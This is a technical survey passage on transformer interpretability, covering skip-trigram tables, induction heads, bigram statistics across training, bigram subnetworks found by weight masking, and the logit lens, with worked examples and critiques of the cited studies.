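Its eigenvalues are 1 and 2, but its first column shows that attending to A lowers A's logit by 1 and raises B's by 3. This is possible because the eigenvectors $(1, -1)$ and $(2, -3)$ point in nearly the same direction. If they were at right angles, positive eigenvalues would force every diagonal entry to be positive.

The eigenvalues of a matrix add up to the sum of its diagonal, which is 3 here. Positive eigenvalues therefore guarantee copying only on average. Elhage and colleagues also looked at the diagonal entries, which were mostly positive, and at how often a token raises its own logit more than any other logit. The measures agreed, but the researchers considered none of them a fully reliable definition of copying. In slightly larger models, they saw heads that seemed to copy gender, number or tense from nearby words without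 copying the words.

### Factoring errors

A single head stores each skip-trigram in two separate pieces, one linking the source to the current token and one linking the source to the output. For source $a$, current token $b$ and output $c$, the effect has roughly the form

$$f(a, b, c) = f_1(a, b)\, f_2(a, c) .$$

Suppose a head raises "mind" after "keep … in" and "bay" after "keep … at". Both "in" and "at" must then attend to "keep", and the OV column for "keep" must raise both "mind" and "bay". So the head also raises "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues regard this as a bug, though probably a worthwhile trade for the model. They chose their examples partly because they were interesting, but report that such errors are very common in the weights. They did not measure how much the errors add to the loss.

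The direct path can partly hide the error by favouring "mind" over "bay" after "in", whatever the earlier text, since "in mind" is the more common bigram. But the head still wrongly favours "bay" over unrelated tokens such as "fact".

A model with more heads can combine tokens more precisely, since one head can link "in" to "mind" while another links "at" to "bay". This stops working when more skip-trigrams share a source token than there are heads, as *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* points out. The model may then spread the patterns over several heads, which researchers call attention superposition. *Progress on Attention*, by Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, reports preliminary work on this possibility. Where it occurs, a table for one head may have no clear interpretation by itself.

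### How much the tables explain

Even without superposition, the tables are unwieldy. Each head has two, and each table is the size of a full bigram table, about 2.5 billion entries. Twelve heads have about 60 billion entries in total, derived from a model with only about 80 million weights. Elhage and colleagues compare understanding the model to understanding a giant linear regression or a large database. A person can look up and interpret any entry but can't keep all of them in mind.

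A zero entry in one head's table does not mean that the model lacks that skip-trigram, because another head may already implement it. QK scores, like the logits in a bigram table, are not comparable between current tokens, because adding the same number to all the scores for the current token "in" leaves its attention weights unchanged.

The biggest limitation is that attention-only models lack feed-forward layers, which hold about two thirds of the parameters in a standard transformer. Many of a standard transformer's attention heads also use the output of feed-forward layers, so Elhage and colleagues expect their method to cover less than the remaining third.

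### What a second attention layer changes

In a one-layer model, the attention score between two tokens is a fixed entry in a table, apart from the effects of position. In a second layer, the query and key come from a residual stream that contains the outputs of earlier heads. With 12 heads in the first layer, the query and key are each a sum of 13 terms, so the score expands into 169 terms. Most of these involve tokens at positions other than the two that the score connects.

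Elhage and colleagues distinguish three ways an earlier head's output can affect a later head. Q-composition changes the later head's query, K-composition changes its key, and V-composition changes the vector it moves. With V-composition, the logits still have a simple form, because the two heads act like one "virtual" head with attention pattern $A^{h_2}A^{h_1}$ and OV matrix $W_{OV}^{h_2}W_{OV}^{h_1}$. Q- and K-composition change the attention pattern itself, so its scores can't be written as a fixed table over token pairs.

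This makes induction heads possible. Suppose a tokenizer splits "Dursley" into "D", "urs" and "ley", and the name has already appeared once. A first-layer head that always attends to the previous token has added information about "D" to the residual stream at "urs". When "D" appears again, a second-layer head's query from "D" matches the key at "urs" because that key carries this information. The head attends to "urs" and its OV circuit copies the token, which raises the logit of "urs" as the next token.

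If the earlier "urs" is at position $j$ and the new "D" at position $i$, the term of the score that does this is

$$t_i^\top \left( W_E^\top W_{QK}^{h_2} W_{OV}^{h_1} W_E \right) t_{j-1} .$$

An induction head compares the current token with the token before the source. It needs only to recognise a repeated token and copy its successor, so it can copy "urs" after "D" without having learned that "urs" follows "D". A one-layer model can copy "urs" only if its weights already favour attention from "D" to "urs".

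Elhage and colleagues tested this account on sequences of random tokens repeated three times. The heads attended to the correct earlier positions, although bigram statistics from training could not have helped. The weights were also consistent with the account, since both the matrix in brackets and the OV circuits of these heads had strongly positive eigenvalues. Elhage and colleagues had selected the heads for the size of their K-composition, which does not determine its sign.

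A software error affected the original diagram of composition in the two-layer model. The corrected version kept the link between the induction heads and the previous-token head, but it showed that two of the induction heads also rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens, so the real circuit is more complicated than the minimal version. V-composition contributed little, as removing all the virtual heads while holding the attention patterns fixed had a fairly small effect on the loss, though this result is for one small model.

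Experiments with artificial languages clarify the difference between one and two layers. In a first-order Markov chain, the probabilities of the next token depend only on the current one, as in a bigram table. *Attention with Markov* reports that transformers with two or more layers consistently develop an induction head on such data and use it to estimate bigram probabilities from the input sequence. Single-layer models learn the chain's probabilities directly, but training often gets stuck at a solution that predicts only the overall token frequencies. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) shows by construction that two layers are also enough for chains in which the next token depends on any fixed number of previous tokens.

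These estimates need not be simple counts. D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, construct a two-layer circuit that compares the last $k$ tokens with every earlier stretch of $k$ tokens. The attention to each stretch grows exponentially with the number of matching positions. For $k = 1$, suppose the current token is A and the sequence contains ten earlier transitions. Two started from A and both led to B, while two of the other eight also led to B. If a match multiplies the attention by 4, the circuit gives B a probability of

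$$\frac{4 \times 2 + 2}{4 \times 2 + 8} = 0.625 .$$

Counting only the exact matches would give 1, and ignoring the current token would give 0.4. The circuit's estimate falls between the two, as with the smoothing that older n-gram models use for rare contexts. A special token at the start of the sequence can add a constant to all the counts, so that unseen successors don't get a probability of zero. D'Angelo and colleagues found the predicted attention patterns in trained transformers, but they studied only Markov chains, not natural language. Such a circuit computes a new n-gram table from each text, so multiplying out the embedding and unembedding cannot recover the table.

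### N-gram tables from larger models

Several researchers have tried to extend the method to models with feed-forward layers. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) simplifies the problem with a bilinear feed-forward layer, whose output depends on products of pairs of inputs, so its weights directly give the interactions between tokens. For one head of a single-layer model, 99 of the 100 largest weights for predicting a quotation mark matched a verb such as "say" or "whisper" followed by a comma or colon. Such a layer can combine the earlier token with the current one, so it could in principle correct factoring errors. But most large models do not have bilinear layers, and a pattern among the largest weights does not show how much of the prediction they account for.

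In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder on the output of every head in GPT-2 small, a standard model with 12 blocks. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a vector as a combination of a few directions, called features, from a large learned set. They then derived rules from the weights. For example, the rule "if … then" means that a feature becomes active at "then" when "if" came earlier.

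About 100 rules of this type described a majority of the features well, but they worked less well in later layers. The test was fairly easy because the rules only had to separate the texts that activated a feature most strongly from texts that did not activate it at all. The rules also predict when a feature is active, not which next token it favours, so they support only part of the skip-trigram account.

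Friedman and colleagues also found this competition for attention in practice. One feature is active at "com" after "://", as in a web address, but an earlier "twitter" draws attention away from "://" and suppresses the feature. The paper's estimates of the share of features with such a distractor range from over a quarter to a majority. In the first layer, adding more copies of a distractor to the start of a text suppressed the feature further. The researchers also found features that depend on how often a word has appeared, which a rule about a single earlier token cannot express.

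*Jet Expansions of Residual Computation* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct attempt to build n-gram tables for large models. A feed-forward layer applies a non-linear function to a sum, so its output can't be divided neatly among the terms. Chen and colleagues approximate the function around each term separately, using truncated Taylor series known as jets, and collect the rest in a remainder. In the simplest version, one term passes through the layer as if it were the whole residual stream.

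The bigram table comes from evaluating only the paths that avoid attention (the direct path and paths through one feed-forward layer) for every token in the vocabulary. Paths through one attention head give trigrams. The method needs no text, but it ignores position embeddings. The highest-scoring pairs in the fully trained OLMo-7B include "its own", "make sure" and "more than". Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on code moves programming terms such as "kwargs" up the table.

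It is less certain that the tables describe what the models do. Chen and colleagues removed components and measured the effect on the logits that the tables had associated with them. For a feed-forward layer in Llama-2-7B linked to the suffixes "-ing" and "-ity", the logits fell by 9.69 and 11.93. The effects of attention heads in the first block of OLMo-7B were much smaller:

| Pattern linked to the head | Change in logit after removal |
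|---|---|
| Mathematics and LaTeX | −0.1570 |
| Dates | −0.0093 |
| "for … purposes" | −0.0019 |
| "into account" | −0.0001 |

A fall of 0.157 reduces a token's odds by about 15%, but a fall of 0.0001 reduces them by only 0.01%. Chen and colleagues suggest that other components may do the same job and that their selection of paths was incomplete. Either would explain the small changes, but would also make the trigram tables a poor guide to how much a head matters. The paper also reports cosine similarities close to 1 between its expansions and the models' logits, but these come from expanding the computation on particular sentences and do not test the n-gram tables. Chen and colleagues say the expansions are not meant to approximate the model in any strict sense.

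Fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour substantially while barely changing its bigram table. Llama-2-7B scored 21.25 on ToxiGen, a test for toxic output, and the chat version, which Meta fine-tuned using human feedback, scored 0. But the probability that the bigram table gave to a list of toxic word pairs fell only from 0.03445 to 0.03377. Chen and colleagues conclude that the chat model still has its toxic knowledge and only hides it. Consistent with this, the chat model produced toxic text in response to the hardest prompts 84% of the time, compared with 88% for the original. However, a bigram table contains no information about longer contexts, so it would also stay nearly the same if fine-tuning had mainly changed how the model responds to them.

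## Bigram prediction in trained models: training records and parameter masking

A model's predictions may never resemble the n-gram table obtained by multiplying out its weights. Researchers can check whether they do by comparing the predictions of checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, with the statistics of the training text. They have also looked for bigram prediction inside finished models by setting most of the weights to zero and testing what the model predicts with the rest.

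### The bigram stage of training

Chang and Bergen (2021), in *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, trained four small models on books and Wikipedia articles and tested each at about 200 points during training. One was a GPT-2-style transformer with 108 million parameters. The others were BERT, a transformer that predicts hidden tokens from the text on both sides, and two LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time. At each checkpoint, the researchers measured the average KL divergence to the model's predictions from the bigram distribution and from the unigram distribution, which gives each token its overall frequency whatever the context.

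All four models approached the unigram distribution first, even where this made their predictions worse. For example, "lollipop" occurs less often than random guessing would predict, but the LSTM's surprisal for the word still shifted towards the unigram value. The divergence from the bigram distribution also fell during this phase, mostly as a side effect of the models approaching the unigram distribution, which is similar to the bigram one. The two were 3.86 bits apart on average for the models that read from left to right. But after the models began to move away from the unigram distribution, they kept getting closer to the bigram distribution for a while before moving away from that too.

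Chang and Bergen argue that the two transformers had no architectural reason to favour adjacent tokens, since their position embeddings were initialized randomly. This is true of BERT, which has to use position to find a masked token's neighbours. It is less convincing for GPT-2, because the current token's embedding is already in the residual stream where the model predicts the next token.

Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, repeated the test on 1,418 checkpoints of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They correlated each model's log-probability for a word with the word's n-gram log-probability, for n from 1 to 5. The correlations peaked in order of increasing n, and those for small n then fell, most of all in the larger models. Mamba and RWKV models, which are not transformers,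 went through the same sequence. They also trained 18 models, using six random seeds for each of three architectures (a Pythia-style transformer, Mamba and RWKV). For a given seed, all three architectures saw the same text in the same order. From step 80 onwards, predictions correlated at 0.93 or more across seeds and architectures. The bigram stage therefore seems to come from next-token training in general, and its existence is not evidence for any particular mechanism inside a transformer.

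Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, timed the bigram stage in a model of about 3 million parameters, with two attention layers and no feed-forward layers. At each checkpoint they estimated how freely the weights could vary without changing the loss, and they drew a stage boundary wherever this estimate levelled off, so the boundaries did not depend on n-grams. The first stage ran from step 0 to step 900. Around its end, the cross-entropy between the bigram frequencies and the model's predictions reached its minimum, 0.3 nats above the entropy of the bigram distribution. This gap is the KL divergence, and it means that the model gave tokens drawn from the bigram distribution about 74% of their bigram probability, as a geometric average.

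Removing the position embeddings began to affect the loss only after step 900, which is consistent with the model using little besides the current token until then. Between steps 900 and 6,500, the model learned common sequences of three and four tokens. The previous-token heads that induction relies on formed between steps 6,500 and 8,500, and the induction heads formed between steps 8,500 and 17,000. Hoogland and colleagues found similar stage boundaries in runs with other random seeds, but they do not claim that all transformers develop this way.

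### Leaving the bigram distribution without losing it

The divergence can rise later in training even if the model still stores the bigram table, because a model that learns to use context has to move away from the bigram distribution. At the minimum of the loss, a model's predictions should match the bigram probabilities when averaged over all positions with the same current token, at least if the direct path can take any values. The predictions at individual positions can still differ from those probabilities. Suppose "korea" follows "north" 40% of the time, and a model gives it a probability of 0.75 in half of the contexts and 0.05 in the other half. The average is right, but the mean KL divergence from the bigram distribution to the model's predictions (counting only "korea" and "anything else") is 0.6 bits.

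In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) tested this by changing the input. They generated text from a bigram model of the Pile, the training data of the Pythia models, and measured the loss of Pythia checkpoints on it. Each token in such text depends only on the one before, so relying on longer patterns from real English makes predictions worse. The loss first fell, then rose as the models came to rely on those patterns. Later in training it fell again, to below its earlier minimum. Belrose and colleagues attribute this second fall to in-context learning, in which the models adapt to the unusual text as they read it. A model can do that only if it still has bigram statistics or can estimate them from the text. A single text is too short to estimate more than a small part of a bigram table with billions of entries, so the result suggests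 that the models retain much of their bigram knowledge.

*The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) reports that released Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Pythia models also encode the unigram distribution, in a single direction. In Pythia, this direction is absent at initialisation and closely fits the token frequencies within a few thousand training steps.

### Why bigrams are learned so early

*How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (Im, Oh and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation based on the gradients at the start of training. It analyses an attention-only transformer whose residual stream has one coordinate per vocabulary token. The model needs no embedding matrix, and its output matrix is a full table over token pairs, with no limit on rank.

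The derivative from the zero-layer model already gives their main formula. An untrained model with weights near zero assigns every token the probability $1/V$, so the first step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ changes the entry for $b$ after $a$ by $\eta\,P(a)\,(P(b \mid a) - 1/V)$. The predictions hardly change over the next few steps, so each step adds nearly the same amount. After $s$ steps the entry is

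$$M_{ab} \approx s\,\eta\,P(a)\left( P(b \mid a) - \frac{1}{V} \right) .$$

Im and colleagues prove that this remains a good approximation when the attention layers train at the same time. The error, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared errors across all matrix entries, is at most $3s^2\eta^2$.

The attention layers start more slowly because they depend on the output matrix. While that matrix is zero, no gradient reaches the value matrices, which determine what each head writes to the residual stream. While the value matrices are zero, it makes no difference where the heads attend. The leading terms are therefore proportional to $\eta$ for the output matrix, $\eta^2$ for the value matrices and $\eta^4$ for the attention scores. After five steps at a learning rate of 0.005, the factors in front of these terms are 0.025, 0.00025 and about 0.00000002. The terms also differ in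 size, but the gap between the factors is a plausible reason why models learn bigrams before patterns that need attention.

The entries in this early table are linear in the probabilities, whereas the table that minimises the loss contains log-probabilities. A successor with a probability of 0.001 therefore gets almost the same entry as one with 0.00001, although their optimal logits differ by 4.6. Frequent successors of frequent tokens are the first to get large entries.

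The theorem covers only about five training steps for the three-layer model that Im and colleagues trained on simple children's stories, with sequences of 200 tokens and a learning rate of 0.005. In practice the formula held for much longer, with the cosine similarity between the actual and predicted output matrices staying above 0.998 for 100 passes through the data. With a learning rate ten times as high, all the matrices still had similarities above 0.7 after 100 passes, when the loss had fallen from 8.00 (a random guess among the 3,000 words) to 5.35. Cosine similarity ignores the overall size of a matrix, so these figures measure agreement in the pattern of the entries, not their scale.

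Im and colleagues also examined Pythia-1.4B up to training step 512. Because it has feed-forward layers and a much narrower residual stream, they compared similarities between tokens instead of weights. The agreement was strong at first and then weakened, beginning in the early layers. This comparison used the formulas for the value matrices and attention scores, so it does not test whether $W_U W_E$ in Pythia starts out as a bigram table.

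### How far n-gram rules describe a finished model

Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, measured how well n-gram statistics can describe a trained model's output. He used rules that each look up part of the recent context in the training data and predict the next token from what followed it there. A rule can keep a token, drop it, or replace it with a wildcard. After "the tired dog", one rule counts what followed "the tired dog", another counts what followed "the dog", and a third counts what followed "the", any one token, and then "dog". There are 378 different rules for contexts of up to seven tokens. At every position in 100 unseen stories, Nguyen chose the rule whose distribution was closest to the prediction of a 160-million-parameter model, and checked whether the most likely token was the same in both. As a baseline, he used a fixed rule that always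 takes the longest recent context found in the training data.

| Maximum context length in tokens | Agreement with the closest rule | Agreement with the fixed rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| 2 | 44.8% | 42.5% |
| 4 | 62.4% | 52.7% |
| 7 | 78.0% | 56.7% |

With one token of context, the rules are just the bigram and unigram tables, so these tables account for the model's top prediction less than a third of the time, even in simple children's stories.

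Nguyen got the 78% for seven tokens by picking each rule after seeing the prediction it had to match, and with hundreds of rules some will match by luck. The fixed rule, which has no such advantage, reached 56.7%. For comparison, the model predicted the correct next token 69.6% of the time. Nguyen calls the rules descriptions, not explanations, because they do not show in advance which one will fit. They worked best where models trained on the same data in a different order agreed with each other, even in some rare contexts.

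During training, the model's distance from rules with up to four tokens of context fell and then rose, while its distance from rules with six or seven tokens kept falling. The other training records show the same progression.

### Searching for a bigram subnetwork

Some of a trained model's weights could still compute bigram predictions even if the model's output differs from them. Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, looked for such weights in GPT-2 and Pythia models with up to about a billion parameters. They define a bigram subnetwork as a subset of the weights that produces bigram predictions when all other weights are set to zero.

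The number of possible subsets is far too large to try them one by one, so they used a method called continuous sparsification. The model's own weights stay frozen, and each is multiplied by a mask value $g_i$ between 0 and 1:

$$g_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-m_i/\tau}} .$$

Training adjusts the numbers $m_i$, which all start at zero, so every weight begins at half strength. The temperature $\tau$ shrinks by a factor of 1.001 at each step, which pushes the mask values towards 0 or 1. For example, if $\tau$ starts at 1, an $m_i$ of 0.05 gives a mask value of 0.51 at first and 0.999 after 5,000 steps. At the end, the researchers round the mask so that it either keeps each weight in full or removes it.

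The search minimises

$$H\big(P, q_g\big) + \lambda\,\bar{g} ,$$

where $P$ is the bigram distribution, $q_g$ is the masked model's prediction and $\bar{g}$ is the average mask value. The first term rewards bigram predictions and the second penalises keeping weights. A higher $\lambda$ gives a smaller subnetwork. With $\lambda = 0$ the search kept about half of the weights, because most of them made little difference either way.

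To evaluate a subnetwork, Chang and Bergen correlated its surprisal for each token of a web text with the bigram surprisal. For every model, the best subnetwork had a correlation above 0.95, while the full models ranged from 0.58 to 0.74. The correlation stopped improving at roughly 10 million weights, whatever the size of the model. For their further analyses they chose smaller subnetworks whose correlations were still close to the best ones:

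| Model | Correlation, full model | Correlation, best subnetwork | Weights in the smaller subnetwork | Correlation, smaller subnetwork |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 0.690 | 0.964 | 7.2 million (8.5%) | 0.953 |
| Pythia 1B | 0.632 | 0.987 | 1.4 million (0.17%) | 0.959 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.624 | 0.979 | 0.9 million (1.1%) | 0.952 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.583 | 0.986 | 0.7 million (0.10%) | 0.946 |

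The Pythia 1B subnetwork produces text that sounds like a bigram model's, with phrases such as "the best way to see the best way to the same time".

These figures are less striking for two reasons. First, correlation ignores scale, so a subnetwork whose surprisals were exactly twice the bigram values would have a correlation of 1, though Chang and Bergen report similar patterns with cross-entropy. Second, the mask never removes embedding, unembedding or normalisation weights, and the percentages exclude the embeddings. In Pythia 1B, the 1.4 million selected weights are used alongside about 200 million embedding and unembedding weights.

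At every checkpoint, the first feed-forward layer held the largest share of the selected weights. By the end of training, attention layers held 17.9% of the Pythia 1B subnetwork, mostly in the matrices that determine what a head writes. Other layers probably matter for bigrams too, since Voita and colleagues, cited by Chang and Bergen, found neurons that promote likely next tokens throughout the layers of OPT, another family of models.

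Subnetworks provide further evidence that models retain bigram knowledge after the bigram stage. In Pythia 1B, they matched the bigram distribution best around step 4,000, over 2,000 steps after the full model had begun to move away from it. An estimated 500,000 weights were enough for a correlation of 0.949 at that point, compared with 0.919 at the end of training. Chang and Bergen suggest that the model had partly adapted the same weights for more complex predictions.

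### From current-token to next-token coordinates

The concentration in the first layer is consistent with a change in the residual stream. Chang and Bergen recorded the activations at each layer for 128,000 tokens and fitted two linear maps per layer, one from its activations back to the input embeddings and one forward to the final activations. They then measured how much each map rotates its input. A matrix of real numbers can have pairs of complex eigenvalues $a \pm bi$, which correspond to a rotation whose angle depends on the ratio of $b$ to $a$. For example, a matrix that turns a plane by 90 degrees has the eigenvalues $i$ and $-i$. Chang and Bergen used the median angle over all the eigenvalues as a rough distance between two sets of activations.

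In GPT-2 large, the first of 36 layers rotated the vectors a median of 56.2 degrees away from the input embeddings. It reduced their angle to the output activations by about a third, from 70.5 to 46.3 degrees, which left them closer to the output than to the input.

The bigram subnetworks reproduced much of this turn. In the Pythia 160M subnetwork, the rotation to the output activations fell from 68.5 to 34.5 degrees in the first layer. Random subnetworks with the same number of weights in each part of the model had much weaker effects. The Pythia 1B subnetwork reproduced the turn less fully than the others, though still more than a random one. It also matched the full model in which layers had similar activation covariances and which had dissimilar ones, whereas a random subnetwork left the activations almost unchanged from layer to layer.

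Eigenvalue angles are only a loose measure of how far vectors move. The matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 10 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

has no rotation by this measure, since both eigenvalues are 1, but it turns the vector $(0, 1)$ by 84 degrees. The final activations also depend on earlier tokens, which a map from the current token's embedding cannot take into account. The measurement is therefore better evidence for a large change in the first layer than for any exact share of the way from input to output.

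A rotation of this kind could explain why the direct path alone is a poor bigram table in these models. The embedding may contain the right information about a token's successors, but in different coordinates from the unembedding's, and a layer between them can convert one to the other.

### Removing the subnetwork

Chang and Bergen next removed the bigram subnetworks from the full models. The loss rose sharply, and the models repeated a single frequent token. GPT-2 large, for example, produced only line breaks. Removing a random subnetwork with the same number of weights in each part of the model had almost no effect.

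For comparison, they used the same search to find "optimal" subnetworks, which match the full model's predictions as closely as possible with few weights. The predictions of the smallest of these correlated more with bigram predictions than with the full model's. Bigram prediction seems to be the most efficient use of weights when a model can keep only a small fraction of them. Removing a bigram subnetwork hurt the model's performance about as much as removing an optimal one, and sometimes more, although the optimal subnetworks were slightly larger.

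The two subnetworks also shared many weights. In Pythia 1B, the optimal subnetwork contained 0.93% of the model's weights but 38.0% of the bigram subnetwork. This is 15.3 times the overlap expected if each subnetwork's weights were chosen at random, keeping the same number in each part of the model. The ratio was 12.7 for GPT-2 large and 3.8 for Pythia 160M, where both subnetworks make up a much larger share of the model.

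These comparisons are all limited because the random choices match the number of weights in each part of the model but not their size. Large weights usually affect the output more, so if both searches favoured them, the subnetworks would overlap more than chance predicts even if they did different things. For the same reason, removing randomly chosen weights would affect the output less. Random subnetworks also matched for weight size would help to show whether size explains these results.

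### Are the subnetworks sufficient and necessary?

Chang and Bergen conclude that bigram subnetworks are both sufficient and necessary for basic next-token prediction. They call a subnetwork sufficient if adding it to a minimal network, here one with only embeddings, unembedding and normalisation, produces the behaviour. The correlations above 0.95 support sufficiency. But sufficiency in this sense is weaker than it sounds, because a search over hundreds of millions of weights may find a combination that predicts bigrams even if those weights never served that purpose in the full model.

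Their own controls show that this is a real possibility. They repeated the search, without a penalty for keeping weights, in models where some or all of the weights were random. They also tested the embeddings and unembeddings without any layers, and with a fitted linear map in place of the layers:

| Correlation with bigram surprisal | Pythia 160M | Pythia 1B | GPT-2 small (retrained) |
|---|---|---|---|
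| Subnetwork of the trained model | 0.964 | 0.987 | 0.987 |
| Subnetwork, all weights random | 0.787 | 0.896 | 0.759 |
| Subnetwork, all random except embeddings and unembeddings | 0.965 | 0.986 | 0.974 |
| Embeddings and unembeddings, no layers | 0.305 | 0.628 | 0.680 |
| Embeddings and unembeddings, linear map between them | 0.615 | 0.936 | 0.921 |

With trained embeddings, a subnetwork of random layers matches bigram statistics almost as well as a subnetwork of trained layers. A high correlation therefore mainly shows that the trained embeddings and unembeddings contain most of the necessary information, and that masking can select weights to connect them. It is not evidence that training stored bigram statistics in the layers. A single linear map reaches a correlation above 0.92 in Pythia 1B and GPT-2 small, but only 0.615 in Pythia 160M.

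The embeddings and unembeddings do not give bigram predictions on their own. Their correlation is 0.628 in Pythia 1B, about the same as the full model's, but far lower in Pythia 160M. Chang and Bergen conclude that the layer weights are still necessary. Prediction does require something to connect the embedding to the unembedding, but the controls suggest that these particular weights need not have been trained to do so.

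A small subnetwork of trained weights is harder to dismiss, because the controls with random layers had no penalty for keeping weights. We therefore don't know whether 0.17% of Pythia 1B's weights could reach a correlation of 0.959 if the layers were random. If they could not, the trained layers would have to contain an unusually compact connection between embeddings and unembeddings. Chang and Bergen did search with a penalty at checkpoint zero and found lower correlations than after training, but the embeddings at that checkpoint were random too.

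They acknowledge that their search might be powerful enough to find bigram predictors anywhere, but argue that the ablations, the overlap with optimal subnetworks and the turn in the first layer would be unlikely if the selected weights were arbitrary. The ablations are the strongest evidence, because they test the trained model as it normally works. There is no control for weight size, but a collapse after removing 0.17% of the non-embedding weights is still good evidence that the model depends on those weights.

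Chang and Bergen define a subnetwork as necessary for a behaviour if removing it removes that behaviour, ideally while the rest of the model keeps its other abilities. But they claim sufficiency and necessity for different behaviours: the subnetwork is sufficient for bigram prediction and necessary for reasonable next-token prediction of any kind.

The ablated models repeated one token, whereas a model that had lost only its bigram knowledge should still be able to copy a repeated name or complete a long memorised phrase. This is probably because later layers depend on the output of the first one. For example, if a first-layer weight helps to convert "D" into coordinates that both a bigram rule and an induction head use, the search would keep the weight because the bigram rule depends on it, but removing it would also disable the induction head. Setting weights to zero can also give later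 layers inputs unlike any they received in training, which raises the loss without removing any particular knowledge.

The rise in loss therefore doesn't measure how much bigram statistics contribute to the model. A more specific test would compare losses on different kinds of token. For instance, a researcher could remove the subnetwork and rerun Elhage and colleagues' test on repeated sequences of random tokens. If the model could no longer copy them, the removed weights must also serve other purposes.

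The subnetworks may not be unique, since Chang and Bergen say that other weights may be able to produce the same predictions. They also do not claim that the full model makes a bigram prediction in its early layers and then improves on it. Determining whether it does would require decoding the intermediate activations. They consider the unembedding alone unreliable for this in early layers, where most of the subnetwork lies, and a fitted linear map may create a bigram prediction that the model never made.

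## Decoding intermediate activations: the logit lens

The logit lens decodes an intermediate state of the residual stream with the model's own output stage. It has no fitted parameters, so it can't construct a bigram prediction in the way that a fitted linear map can. For the state $x^\ell$ after block $\ell$, the reading is

$$q_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\big( W_U\, N(x^\ell) \big) .$$

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, show what this formula assumes about the rest of the model. The final state is the intermediate state plus everything that the later blocks add:

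$$x^L = x^\ell + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L} \left( a_k + f_k \right) .$$

Setting the sum to zero and applying the output stage to what remains gives $q_\ell$. The reading is therefore the exact output of a shorter model that stops after block $\ell$. Removing blocks from the end is simpler than removing one from the middle, because the remaining blocks never depended on them and so produce the same outputs. Only the normalisation changes, since it divides by $\sigma(x^\ell)$ instead of $\sigma(x^L)$. Because of this change, the difference between two successive readings is not the contribution of the block between them to the final logits.

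### A small example

Suppose a model of width 2 has three blocks and uses RMSNorm. Its input is "The Eiffel Tower is in", and only three next tokens matter: "the", "central" and "Paris". Their rows in $W_U$ are $(2, 0)$, $(1.2, 1.6)$ and $(0, 2)$. The state starts at $(4, -3)$, and the three blocks add $(0, 3)$, $(0, 3)$ and $(-4, 2)$.

After block 1 the state is $(4, 0)$. Its root mean square is 2.83, so the normalised vector is $(1.41, 0)$ and the logits are 2.83, 1.70 and 0. The softmax turns these into the second row of the table:

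| State | Vector | "the" | "central" | "Paris" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (4, −3) | 0.89 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| After block 1 | (4, 0) | 0.72 | 0.23 | 0.04 |
| After block 2 | (4, 3) | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| After block 3 | (0, 5) | 0.04 | 0.35 | 0.61 |

The last row is the model's actual output. The table alone doesn't establish whether the sequence from "the" to "central" to "Paris" reflects steps in the model's reasoning, because that depends on what the later blocks do, which the table doesn't show.

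### The first observations on GPT-2

The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in a 2020 blog post, *interpreting GPT*. The post's main example applies the lens to the largest GPT-2, with 48 blocks and a width of 1,600, on part of the GPT-3 paper's abstract. In the earliest layers, the top token was often nonsense. In later layers, it tended to be the right part of speech or to fit the style of the text, and then the guesses improved, though not every token went through all of these stages.

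For example, after "an aut", the lens gave "oreceptor" before the model predicted the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175", the lens gave "million", but the model's final prediction was a comma. The text continued with "billion", so the readings converged on the model's output whether or not it was right. In most cases, the final top token was already among the leading candidates by the middle layers.

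GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens, so applying the lens to a token's embedding gives that token. The blog post also reports that after one block, the input token was hardly ever the top prediction. Judged by the KL divergence from the final distribution, the state seemed to jump from input to output in a single step and then converge smoothly.

A reader pointed out that KL divergence is not a distance, so it can't support this picture of a path. When nostalgebraist measured the divergence from the input distribution instead, the jump after the first block remained but was far smaller. The input token often kept a rank in the hundreds or thousands, which is fairly high in a vocabulary of about 50,000. GPT-2 had therefore not discarded its input, although the top-ranked tokens suggested that it had. In a model with untied embeddings, the input token's absence from the top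 ranks would be even weaker evidence that the model had discarded it. A token's embedding and unembedding vectors are almost at right angles in the untied OLMo-1B, so the lens would probably not give the input token even before the first block.

One test used a text that repeats the phrase "when people say plasma". GPT-2 correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the word ranked poorly in the readings until the last few layers. At the first "plasma", the input token kept an unusually high rank. This fits a mechanism in which the model stores a rare word at its own position and an attention head copies it in a late layer. But "G" and "PT", which were also new in their passage, did not keep high ranks.

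The blog post also considers whether the state after the first block represents the kind of word that usually follows the current token, which would be a bigram prediction. nostalgebraist was not convinced, because the earliest readings should then look like guesses made without context. Often they did, but just as often they were oddities such as "Garland". Chang and Bergen later found evidence of a large turn towards the output in the first layer, which makes the idea more plausible. The oddities could mean that the state holds no bigram prediction, or that it holds one in coordinates that $W_U$ does not decode.

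The architecture does not guarantee that intermediate coordinates match the final ones. As *interpreting GPT* notes, a model could rotate its vectors between layers and compute exactly the same output. In the small example, block 1 could add $(-4, 7)$, leaving the state at $(0, 4)$, and block 2 could add $(4, -1)$ to bring it to $(4, 3)$ as before. The output would not change, but the reading after block 1 would give "Paris" a probability of 0.61 instead of 0.04.

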